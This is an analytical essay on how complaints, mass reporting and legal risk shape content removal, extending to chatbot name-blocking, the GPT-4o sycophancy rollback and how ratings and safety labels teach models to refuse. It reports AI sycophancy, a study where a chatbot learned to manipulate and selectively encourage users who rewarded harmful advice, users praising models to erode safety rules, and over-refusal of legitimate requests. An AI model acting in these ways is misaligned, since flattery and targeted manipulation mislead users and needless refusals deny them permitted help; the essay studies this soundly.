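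These cases show that people organise complaints when they expect them to work, but not how much complaints increase as a platform becomes more responsive. A company could measure that by acting on complaints more readily in some randomly chosen communities than in others, then comparing how many complaints followed in each group.

### What one report changes

Jiménez-Durán ran an experiment on Twitter to measure the effect of a single report. In July and August 2020, an algorithm collected 6,148 tweets in batches, each tweet by a different user. Almost all used a slur against disabled people, usually to insult someone directly, and the other 2% used a term that denies the Holocaust. Twitter's rules on hateful conduct covered both. The day after each batch was collected, Jiménez-Durán reported a random half of it, using 11 accounts but filing only one report per tweet.

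Within three weeks Twitter had removed 2.1% of tweets in the unreported half and 3.5% in the reported half. Reporting a tweet therefore raised its chance of removal by two-thirds, but only by 1.4 percentage points, or about one extra removal for every 71 reports. If a report takes half a minute, each extra removal takes about 36 minutes of work. That is a lot for one annoyed person, but a group of seventy could do it by filing about one report each.

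Reports had no significant effect on whether Twitter suspended the reported users or hid their posts from search. The reports may have had effects that outsiders couldn't see. For 6.2% of them, Twitter sent a message saying it had found a violation, but no penalty was visible, perhaps because Twitter had temporarily locked the account.

Jiménez-Durán chose at random which tweets to report, so the difference in removals shows that reports cause some removals, which the *EastEnders* case could not show. But Twitter's own rules prohibited these tweets. The experiment doesn't show whether a report can get a lawful post removed when it breaks no rule, or what a hundred reports would do. It is also evidence about one company in 2020, before it changed owners and revised its policies several times.

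### Does the number of reports matter?

In *When AI moderation becomes a weapon*, a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre article about Ethiopia, creators blamed organised reporting for sudden suspensions and removals. Some of them had millions of followers. The Centre reported that accounts with no earlier violations were suddenly receiving repeated penalties, often during a quarrel with a rival or after posting something that challenged a popular narrative. TikTok responded to the article in April 2026 and denied that organised reporting has this effect.

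TikTok (2026) replied that it reviews a video when users report it and acts on "violations of our rules, not the number of reports". It said the article offered only "a few anecdotal opinions" as evidence of mass-reporting services. It added that it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed worldwide between October and December 2025.

The company is right that the evidence is anecdotal. A creator who loses an account soon after a quarrel can't see who filed reports or why a reviewer acted. Meisner's study has the same limit. Meisner interviewed creators who had been through mass reporting, and their accounts are good evidence of what it is like and how little platforms helped afterwards. But they can't show how often mass reporting succeeds, because the study did not include creators whose attackers failed.

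TikTok's restoration figure doesn't settle the matter either. It covers all removals, most of which may have nothing to do with organised reports. If TikTok removed a million videos, including 2,000 harmless ones taken down because of mass reporting, restoring all 2,000 would add only 0.2 percentage points to the restoration rate. The figure also leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed.

TikTok's rule could be exactly as it describes and the number of reports could still matter, because each new review is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a reviewer wrongly removes a harmless video 2% of the time. If TikTok combines 50 reports into one review, the risk to the video is 2%. If it reviews the video afresh after each report, and each mistake is independent of the others, the risk is

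1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Under the second procedure, no reviewer counts reports, but the people who file them still usually get their way. TikTok doesn't make clear in its statement which procedure it follows. Real reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent, because a video that confuses one reviewer will probably confuse the next. The true risk would therefore lie somewhere between the two figures.

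The accuracy of the reviews matters even more. *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* argues that automated moderation is less accurate in Amharic, Tigrigna and Afaan Oromo because developers have less training text in these languages. If this raised the error rate from 2% to 10%, a harmless video reviewed seven separate times would have a 52% chance of removal. Organised reporting is therefore likely to work best where a company has invested least in reviewing. This is consistent with the Ethiopian complaints but does not prove them.

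Reports also determine which posts get reviewed. Crawford and Gillespie wrote in 2014 that YouTube and Twitter relied entirely on users' reports to start a review. Suppose a hundred videos arguably break a vague rule, and an organised group reports only the ten it dislikes. The platform may apply its rule correctly to all ten, but the group has chosen whose videos were reviewed.

### Whose posts come down

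In Jiménez-Durán's survey, members of minorities were more likely than others to say that someone had reported them or that Twitter had penalised them. The survey defined minorities broadly, including people who were not white, not heterosexual or not Christian, among others. Minority respondents also experienced more harassment and filed more reports themselves.

This seems to conflict with *Who Gets Flagged?*, which found that an author's race and gender made no difference. But that experiment held the text constant and asked a cross-section of the public to judge it. On a real platform, people write about different things and have different enemies. Harassers looking for a Black woman to report are not a cross-section of the public, and a few groups of them could produce many reports even if most people are fair.

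Rules can also produce unequal results without any hostile reporters. In ASU News' *Professor* (2022), a researcher summarised four panel discussions about TikTok and described a recurring sequence. Someone calls a Black creator a racial slur, and the creator repeats the slur in a reply video to explain what happened. TikTok then removes the reply for breaking its rules, while the original stays up. Jiménez-Durán had a similar problem when designing the Twitter experiment. A pilot version that included slurs about race, religion, gender and sexuality picked up many harmless tweets, because people often use such words about their own group. Feezell and colleagues cite two studies from 2019 in which automated classifiers were more likely to label posts in Black English as abusive.

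The researcher's other example is closer to a heckler's veto: a crowd reports a disabled creator's video as offensive, and TikTok takes it down. By the researcher's account, the objection alone was enough, whereas the video that repeated a slur may have broken the letter of a rule. Unequal removals can come from either process, and also from groups breaking rules at different rates. The Twitter survey recorded only how often people said they were penalised, so it can't separate these causes. To do that, someone would have to collect the removed posts and judge each one against the rules without knowing who wrote it.

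Creators often can't tell why their audience has suddenly shrunk. They may suspect a campaign of reports when the cause is a classifier or an ordinary change in the ranking software, and this suspicion can affect what they are willing to post even if it is wrong. Duffy and Meisner (2022), in *Platform governance at the margins*, interviewed 30 creators from marginalised groups or stigmatised genres, who thought platforms enforced their rules unevenly.

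### Reports that platforms ignore

Many people who report abuse complain instead that nothing happens. The writers and journalists in PEN America's *Shouting into the Void* used the title phrase to describe reporting harassment to a platform. Jiménez-Durán found that Twitter removed only 3.5% of reported tweets containing slurs within three weeks.

Removals were also rare in a much larger sample of about 200,000 random tweets. Within a month, Twitter had removed the tweet or suspended its author for only 2.6% of the tweets that an automated tool rated as highly toxic, compared with about 2% of all the tweets. Jiménez-Durán also reports higher rates for two samples of tweets that human judges called hate speech, but these samples were very small: the 3.6% rate represents two suspended authors, and the 9.1% rate represents one.

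Users' reports catch real violations. Twitter's chief executive said in 2020 that algorithms detected 51% of the content the company found to break its rules. User reports probably accounted for much of the rest. A platform that discounted all reports to frustrate organised campaigns would probably miss many of the violations that its algorithms don't detect.

It might also lose some speech that people would otherwise have contributed. Most of the tweets in the experiment were replies. Over the next three weeks, people who had received a reported reply spent an estimated 10% more time posting and liking than those whose attackers were not reported. The increase was 13% when human judges had classed the reply as an attack. The reason is unclear, because reports did not significantly increase deletions in this group. Twitter may have locked some of the attackers' accounts, or told victims who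 had complained themselves that it had taken action.

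## What happens when ignoring a complaint carries legal risk?

Twitter could leave up almost all the tweets that Jiménez-Durán reported because American law seldom punishes a platform for ignoring a user's report. If a host (a company that stores or links to other people's material) ignores a legal notice, however, it may have to pay damages or a fine far larger than anything it earns from a single post.

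A host that cares only about money will remove an item when

(chance of liability) × (cost of liability) > what the host earns from the item

Suppose 400 people would each pay a dollar to read an essay, and the host earns $2 from the adverts beside it. Someone sends a notice claiming the essay infringes a copyright, for which American courts can award up to $150,000 per work. If the host thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of having to pay that, keeping the essay up has an expected cost of $15. That is more than the $2 the host earns, so it removes the essay.

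The host would keep the essay only if the chance of liability were below 1 in 75,000. If it stood to lose the full $400 that the essay is worth to readers, it would accept a risk of up to 1 in 375, which is 200 times higher. Having a lawyer check the notice doesn't solve the problem, because half an hour of the lawyer's time costs more than the host earns from the essay.

This caution is right for some material, such as a stolen private photograph. But the formula leads the host to remove both the photograph and the essay, because it includes neither the victim's harm nor the readers' loss.

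### Two court decisions of 1997

American judges described this problem twice in 1997, in cases about different parts of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. One part made it a crime to send indecent material online to anyone the sender knew to be under 18. The government argued that adults could still talk freely among themselves, since the ban applied only if the sender knew a minor was present.

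The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*. Most chat rooms and newsgroups were open to anyone, so an opponent of the conversation could log on and announce that his 17-year-old child would be there. Everyone else would then know that a minor was present and would risk prosecution if they continued, so the opponent would not need to threaten anyone. The Court called this power a "heckler's veto" and struck down the ban on indecent material.

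The other case began in April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing. Someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack, and told buyers to call "Ken" at Kenneth Zeran's home number. Zeran had nothing to do with it. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and by the end of the month he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. He sued AOL for being too slow to remove the messages.

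Zeran lost because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provides. He had argued that a service should still be liable once it has been told about a defamatory message. Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, answered that a service would then have "a natural incentive simply to remove messages upon notification", whether or not they were defamatory. Anyone who disliked a message could notify the service at no cost, and the service would have to delete the message or risk a lawsuit.

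Zeran's case also shows the drawback of this protection. His complaint was true and urgent, but the law gave AOL no financial reason to act on it. Wilkinson pointed out that Zeran could still sue whoever wrote the messages, but the author was anonymous. The court also had no data on how hosts respond to notices, so its account of their incentives was a prediction.

### Copyright notices

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so copyright provides a test of that prediction. Under a 1998 law, a copyright owner can send a host a takedown notice, and a host that removes the material promptly is safe from a claim for damages. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen hosts and senders of notices about how this works.

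Most of the hosts said they removed material even when they were unsure the claim was valid. Four said they complied with every request. One company, which has a board to review borderline notices, described each decision to reject one as "betting the company". A person whose material is removed can, in theory, sue the host, but would have to meet a high standard of proof, so hosts hardly worry about that risk.

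Services that receive few notices and depend on a loyal community were more willing to reject bad notices, because users who feel mistreated can leave. In the formula, goodwill raises what the host earns by keeping the item. One small team sometimes asks senders to withdraw notices against material that looks like fair use, the limited copying that American law allows for purposes such as criticism and parody. If the sender insists, the team removes the material anyway.

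To find out how many notices are doubtful, Urban and colleagues worked with a team of law students to check a random sample of 1,826 removal requests by hand. The sample came from more than 108 million requests sent between May and October 2013, nearly all to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the sample, the material clearly did not match the work it was supposed to infringe. One request on behalf of HBO, for example, concerned its series *Girls* but targeted an episode of *New Girl*, a different show.

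The reviewers also questioned the validity of 28.4% of requests. Some did not properly identify the work or the material, while others targeted what might have been fair use. These requests may still have been valid, since the reviewers could judge only from the notice and the page.

The sample alone doesn't show how many of the questionable requests Google granted. However, Google reported around that time that it granted 97.5% of all requests. If the same rate applied to the sample, Google granted at least nine-tenths of the questionable requests, even if every request it refused was questionable.

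A critic on a University of Akron blog objects that the study covers only one search engine and uses a small sample. The sample size isn't a serious weakness, because 1,826 randomly chosen requests give a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. The objection about the search engine is stronger, and Urban and colleagues accept that their figures don't describe other services. Over two-thirds of the requests concerned sites for finding or sharing files, and less than 1% concerned blogs or news sites. Most of the errors therefore affected links to films, music and software, and few involved contested content.

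A second sample, of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, is closer to a heckler's veto. Individuals and small businesses sent most of these requests, often against pictures on blogs and social media, and 70.2% raised serious questions about their validity. One person sent more than half of the 1,732 requests, all of them probably invalid. Without that person's requests, the questionable share falls to 36.8%. A single determined sender can therefore distort a system of legal notices, just as a few frequent users can dominate a platform's reports.

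A notice can also keep material offline long enough to matter, even if it later fails. The user can send a counter-notice, but by law the host must wait at least ten days before restoring the material. In October 2008, a month before the presidential election, YouTube took down several of John McCain's campaign commercials after copyright complaints, and ten days was a large part of the remaining campaign. Most hosts receive no more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and hosts said that users find the legal language frightening.

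### The 48-hour rule

A newer American law applies the same method to a much more serious harm. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Victims may face extortion as well as humiliation, and copies can spread faster than anyone can report them.

Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' material have also had to let people request the removal of these images. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary, a platform that receives a valid request must remove the image and its duplicates within 48 hours or face a penalty of $53,088 per violation. A platform that earned a dollar from an image would lose money on average by keeping it if the chance of a penalty exceeded about 1 in 53,000.

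Before the Act passed, digital-rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected that people would use it to get lawful images removed. The two-day deadline leaves little time to establish who is in a picture and whether they agreed to its publication. The Act has no counter-notice procedure, and it protects a platform that removes an image in good faith even if the image turns out to be lawful. So a platform risks a fine if it keeps a picture but almost nothing if it deletes it. Critics expect platforms to rely on automated filters and to remove news photographs, legal pornography and political satire along with abusive images.

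The copyright evidence makes this objection plausible, but two differences limit the comparison. The Act covers only intimate images, so nobody can use it against an essay on abortion. The request must also come from the person in the image or someone acting for them, which makes false requests harder to send in bulk. A slower procedure with more checks would keep a genuine victim's image online for more days.

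The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency that enforces the removal rule, has mostly issued warnings and guidance so far. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports that in May the agency wrote to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, alleging that they had no process for removal requests. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which explains how victims can complain if a platform misses the deadline. The agency does not seem to have followed up with a lawsuit against any platform yet.

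The FTC (2026) invites complaints on its reporting site that a platform failed to remove images quickly or has no process for requesting removal. Both kinds of complaint concern platforms that remove too little, so the agency will learn little from them about lawful pictures that were removed.

### When the company's own model makes the statement

AOL escaped liability because someone else wrote the T-shirt advertisements. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer may not have that defence. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content at all. If they are right, developers face the liability that Wilkinson thought would make online services delete whatever people complained about.

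A complaint can also strengthen a later lawsuit. An American public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A developer can plausibly deny knowing about one false sentence among billions of answers, but this is much harder after the person it describes has sent proof that it is false.

Courts are only beginning to consider such cases. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused Google's request to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. He says Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of sexual assault and linked him to a white supremacist. At this stage, a judge considers only whether the claims could succeed if the plaintiff's allegations are true. According to Claims Journal (2026), Judge Meghan Adams relied on ordinary defamation law and left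 the new questions about AI for later.

The solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking more than $100 million from Google. It says Google's AI-written search summaries contained the false claim that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. A federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. PPC Land counted it among at least six American defamation suits over AI output in about two years.

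Developers have also won such cases. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer had quickly realised it was false, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. A developer therefore can't be sure how such a case will end, and even a small chance of losing is expensive when a claim could reach $100 million.

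### Names that ChatGPT would not print

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, stop partway, delete the text and display an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that just including one of the names in a prompt ended the chat.

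OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" the name David Mayer, and it fixed the problem for that name. Both statements appear in a news report in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI did not explain in either statement why the other names stayed blocked.

Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, linked the blocks to a legal complaint from Hood. ChatGPT had told users that Hood had gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped expose it, and Hood threatened to sue. Edwards says OpenAI created a fixed list of blocked names in April 2023 after a settlement with Hood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* also suspects that OpenAI was avoiding nuisance threats, but it accuses Edwards of presenting speculation as fact. Edwards defended the reporting in a comment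 under the article.

If Edwards is right, Hood's case is unusually direct evidence that a complaint can silence a chatbot. But it doesn't show that the model learned to refuse. The names caused no trouble for programmers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API), which suggests that the block was a separate filter attached to ChatGPT. The case of David Mayer suggests that a name can also be blocked without a complaint, since OpenAI attributed that block to an error and no complaint by anyone of that name has come to light.

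The filter also affected people who weren't involved in any dispute. In an example from the AI Incident Database (2024) copy of Edwards's article, ChatGPT would refuse to help a teacher sort a class list at all if it included a pupil called David Mayer.

### A senator's complaint about Gemma

At the end of October 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wrote to Google to complain about its language model Gemma. According to Fortune (2025), when Gemma was asked whether Blackburn had been accused of rape, it had invented an allegation and supplied links to nonexistent news articles. Google responded within days by removing Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models.

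Google said it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that programmers could still use the model through Google's API. The withdrawal therefore had the sensible purpose of keeping Gemma away from people who might mistake it for a reference work. But people who had used it on the website to draft or summarise text also lost access, although their work had nothing to do with Blackburn.

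In a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), Senator Blackburn rejected Google's explanation that all language models produce such errors and said that removing Gemma from one website did not solve the problem. Google risked more than a defamation suit, since she had recently questioned one of its representatives at a Senate hearing. An ordinary person with the same complaint would probably have had less influence. Legal and political risk thus gives extra weight to complaints from people who can afford lawyers or hold office, whatever the merits of their case.

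### Correcting a statement or blocking a subject

The claims that Hood went to prison and that Blackburn was accused of rape are false, so nobody has a legitimate interest in being told either. These answers were not contested content, and people who ask a developer to stop producing them are not hecklers. The danger to lawful speech comes from the remedy. A *correction* removes the false claim but still lets users ask about the person, whereas a *block* stops the model from discussing the person at all, so users also lose true information.

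Correcting a language model is less certain to work than deleting a defamatory post, because the model writes each answer afresh and may repeat a false claim in new words. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a mayor, and the model gives a false answer 1% of the time, or about 100 times. Even if the developer reduces the errors to an average of one in 10,000 answers, there is still a 63% chance that at least one person, possibly the mayor's lawyer, will receive the false answer.

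Blocking the name reduces the chance of a lawsuit over a false answer almost to zero and takes only a line of code. It also deprives about 9,900 people of an accurate answer, but few of them will cancel a subscription over one name. The developer therefore has a reason to choose the block, even though correcting the error would serve users much better.

One can tell the two remedies apart by asking the model for a well-documented fact about the person, such as which office they hold. After a correction, the model should answer. ChatGPT failed this test for Hood because it could not print his name in any context.

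Blocking names also gives people with something to hide a reason to complain. For example, a chatbot might invent a second fraud conviction for a politician who has a real one, and the politician might truthfully complain about the error. If the developer corrects the answer, voters can still learn about the real conviction, but blocking the politician's name would hide both.

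## Which complaints shape a language model, and do they teach it to refuse?

The filter that kept ChatGPT from printing Brian Hood's name was probably separate from the language model. A complaint can also change the model itself, if it affects the examples, rewards or rules that a developer uses in training. This can happen when a user gives an answer a thumbs-down, when a paid rater labels an output unsafe, or when an outsider such as a newspaper or a government pressures the company. These groups want different things, so their complaints change the model in different ways.

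### Requesters' ratings

People who ask a chatbot for something usually want to get it, so their complaints should mostly discourage refusals. Meta encountered this problem when it tried to train its Meta AI chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users can leave on an answer. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected a million answers, a tenth of which had a heart, and trained a reward model to predict the chance of getting one. The reward model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this barely helped.

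Users leave a heart on only about one message in a thousand, so a missing heart is not really a complaint. But the reward model learned to treat every answer without a heart as a negative example, which lowered the scores of refusals even if nobody minded them.

Users' behavior after a refusal gives stronger evidence that they dislike refusals. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer a nearly identical one the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this as a natural experiment, comparing users who happened to get a refusal with those who happened to get an answer. The public chat logs had enough data to test 13 combinations of model and log. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The method assumes that nothing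 else about the request affected both whether the model refused and whether the user stayed, which is plausible for near-duplicates but impossible to prove.

People also vote against refusals. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. A model's answer won 36% of the time overall, but only 8% if it was a refusal on ethical grounds. According to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were less satisfied with refusals than with answers the AI had made up.

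Yet few of the complaints that users write are about refusals. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied users' replies to answers in two of the public logs that Kireyev also used. They sampled answers that users had criticised, answers that users had praised and answers chosen at random. Refusals made up fewer than 3% of each group and were no more common among the criticised answers than among the others. Most criticism was about poor answers. The study didn't capture complaints from users who left without replying, so it doesn't contradict Kireyev's result.

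Liu and colleagues also noticed that users often praised a model for complying with an improper request. Some of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A developer that rewarded whatever users praised would therefore reward some answers to requests the model should have refused.

### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that its replies were geared too much towards pleasing people. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

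OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Since OpenAI made the changes at the same time, the episode can't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

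The ratings also gave OpenAI no warning of the problem, because a test that counts complaints will not catch a model whose fault is telling people what they want to hear. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' reactions.

Meta ran into similar trouble with the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, list several reasons why users' reactions make a poor training target:

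- Users tend to skip the thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the ratings favour long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a chat, when the character is saying thank you and good night, so the ratings favour flattery.
- The ratio of good to bad ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A reward model can therefore predict a rating from the kind of conversation without judging the answer.

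The last of these could in principle penalize a whole subject if the people who ask about it are hard to please. But Meta's training compared several answers to the same request. A penalty on the subject would lower every answer's score equally, so it would favour a refusal only if the refusal changed the subject.

Meta used predictions of users' reactions to help choose training examples for its characters, but chose not to reward the characters directly for those reactions. It also asked its raters to mark every over-refusal, or *false refusal*. Over 15 versions of the model, false refusals in conversations with real users fell from more than 20% to less than 5%. Many other things changed between versions, but the fall suggests that a developer can reduce over-refusal a good deal by counting it as a failure.

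### Why this is not a heckler's veto

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users revealed their own opinion when they asked about politics, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with each of them, however extreme the opinion. In another test, only 2% of the simulated users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and encourage them, but behaved normally with everyone else.

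Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, so the experiment shows what such training can do, not what it usually does. Still, the result is nearly the opposite of a heckler's veto. A chatbot that agrees with everyone tells a king's supporters one thing and his critics another. That may be bad for both groups, but neither has stopped the other from getting an answer.

People who request an answer can still object to it for the same reasons hecklers do. Someone who asks for both sides of the abortion debate might give the answer a thumbs-down for including the other side. If enough people on each side did this, the model could get better ratings by saying nothing definite. It could also get them by guessing which side each person is on, as happened with the simulated users.

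A developer can't solve the problem by ignoring requesters, because many of their complaints are right. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to improve answers that real users had criticised. According to an AI judge, a small model fixed the fault 53% of the time when it could see the criticism and 26% when it could not. However, only about 48% of the criticisms applied to everyone who might ask the same question. One person, for example, asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan. Training a shared model on that complaint would push it towards giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

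On the whole, complaints from the people who asked for an answer push a chatbot towards agreement and away from refusal. If complaints teach a model to refuse, they are more likely to come from people who did not ask for the answer.

### Raters' safety labels

Raters judge answers to other people's requests and lose nothing if the model declines. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, found signs that this matters. They showed 480 people a range of responses to delicate requests, some with an innocent motive and some with a malicious one. Whatever the motive, participants liked full answers best, followed by partial answers, which give general information without details that someone could act on. Partial answers cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. But the six reward models they tested undervalued partial answers and often favoured refusals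 instead.

Raters often disagree. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers about gender on five-point scales. The people rating an answer gave different scores in 85% of cases. That figure counts even a difference between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it overstates serious conflict. Some of the differences were between groups, with men rating the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. People also rated as toxic about a fifth of the answers they considered emotionally aware.

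More careful raters would not necessarily agree more. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, for which raters had highlighted the words behind their decision. In 73% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two raters had highlighted much the same words. They had noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. AI raters also disagree. According to *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), any two AI models gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the examples in BeaverTails, a widely used dataset.

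### One objection out of five

A developer therefore needs a rule for turning several opinions into one label, and the rule decides how much power a minority of raters has. Suppose that 10% of all raters would object to an answer, and the developer shows it to a panel of five. The chance that the panel includes at least one objector is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

This is the first-complaint rule applied to a panel instead of an audience. The table compares it with a majority vote and with an average that counts an objection as 1 and no objection as 0.

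| Share of all raters who object | Chance of an "unsafe" label if one objection decides | Chance of an "unsafe" label by majority vote | Expected average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 1% | 0.1 |
| 30% | 83% | 16% | 0.3 |
| 60% | 99% | 68% | 0.6 |

If one rater's objection is enough to label an answer unsafe, a small minority can get a large share of contested answers labelled that way. A majority vote almost always discards the opinion of a 10% minority, even though they might be the only raters who recognise an insult aimed at their own group. An average keeps their objection and weights it in proportion to their number.

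Ali and colleagues compared several such rules by training models on the same ratings and measuring how toxic the models' answers were. Toxicity fell by 0.242 on their scale when they kept every rating, by 0.229 when they averaged the ratings, and by 0.158 when they used a majority vote. It fell by only 0.039 when they kept just the answers on which all raters agreed, perhaps partly because that rule discarded most of the data. A developer can therefore take a minority's objections seriously without making each one decisive. But Ali and colleagues did not test a rule under which a single objection decides the outcome, and they did not measure refusals.

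Keeping conflicting labels may do little harm to training. Nie and colleagues had three raters judge which answer in each pair was more engaging. A reward model trained on all the labels was almost exactly as accurate as one trained only on pairs where all three agreed. Safety labels might behave differently, since missing a danger can matter more than misjudging a dull reply.

### Who should judge a slur

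Developers sometimes hope to avoid these conflicts by hiring raters from the group a text is about. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested this on *reclaimed* slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as a sign of pride or friendship. They asked 21 people from three communities (Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women) to judge posts containing a slur historically used against their own community. There were 100 posts for each slur. Agreement within the communities was between 0.06 and 0.21, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

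Part of the trouble was that a short post reveals little about its author. Whether raters would report a post often depended on whether they imagined that the author belonged to the group. Chance and colleagues compared their answers with scores from Perspective API, an automated tool that rates text for toxicity and attacks on identity. For posts containing the n-word, the average gap between the tool's score and the share of raters who would report the post was 0.14 when raters imagined an author who was not Black and 0.42 when they imagined a Black author. The tool therefore scored these posts roughly as if none of the authors were Black. Only six people judged each of these posts, and the recruits came from networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures could easily change in a larger study.

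If raters often label texts with certain words as unsafe, a reward model may learn to penalize the words themselves. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a test in which reward models scored single words as answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. One model scored "freedom" and "love" highly, and another put slurs and "Hitler" near the bottom. But both also gave very low scores to some words for minorities, such as "homosexuals", probably because these words appear more often in rejected training examples than in approved ones. Confirming this would require changing the training data.

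Other studies have found similar biases without tracing their cause. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly on controversial subjects. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports that some reward models changed their preference between two answers when the text was in African American Language. Any of these biases could make a language model treat some requesters or subjects worse, but a low score for a word or dialect does not necessarily lead to a refusal.

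### How a label becomes a refusal

A label affects refusals through the reward that the model gets in training. In a simple version, the reward is

reward = helpfulness − (weight × harm)

Here, "harm" is the reward model's estimate of the chance that an answer would get an "unsafe" label. Suppose someone asks for a frank argument against a church's teaching on divorce. A frank answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and a polite refusal scores 0.1. Nobody labels the refusal unsafe, so its harm score is 0. The weight on harm is 2, and 10% of raters object to the frank answer.

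If the developer averages the raters' labels, the harm score is 0.1 and the frank answer earns 0.8 − (2 × 0.1) = 0.6. The refusal earns only 0.1, so the model learns to answer. The result changes if one objection from a panel of five is enough to mark the answer harmful. With the same raters, opinions and weight, the harm score rises to 0.41 and the answer earns 0.8 − (2 × 0.41) = −0.02. The refusal now scores higher, so the model learns to refuse.

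With these numbers, the frank answer scores higher than the refusal as long as its harm score is below 0.35. Under averaging, up to 35% of raters can object before the model learns to refuse. Under the stricter rule, about 8% is enough. Hiring ten raters per answer instead of five would make refusal more likely under the stricter rule, because if 10% of raters object, the chance of at least one objection would rise to 65%. Even under averaging, objections from 10% of raters would be enough to produce a refusal if the weight on harm were above 7.

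The model might also learn to be vague. Suppose a cautious answer scores 0.5 for helpfulness and only 3% of raters object to it. Under the one-objection rule, its harm score is 0.14, so its reward is about 0.22, higher than that of either the refusal or the frank answer. The requester then gets a bland paragraph on how people differ about divorce. If the reward model undervalues partial answers, as Zheng and colleagues found, even the cautious answer may score lower than a refusal.

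Real training is more complicated than this formula. The closest published example is Meta's experiment with Love reactions, in which Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. But they applied each reward to a separate set of requests, and those for the safety reward were deliberately hostile. The safety reward would therefore not directly penalize an answer to an ordinary question about divorce. It could discourage such an answer only if the model learned caution from the hostile requests and applied it to ordinary ones.

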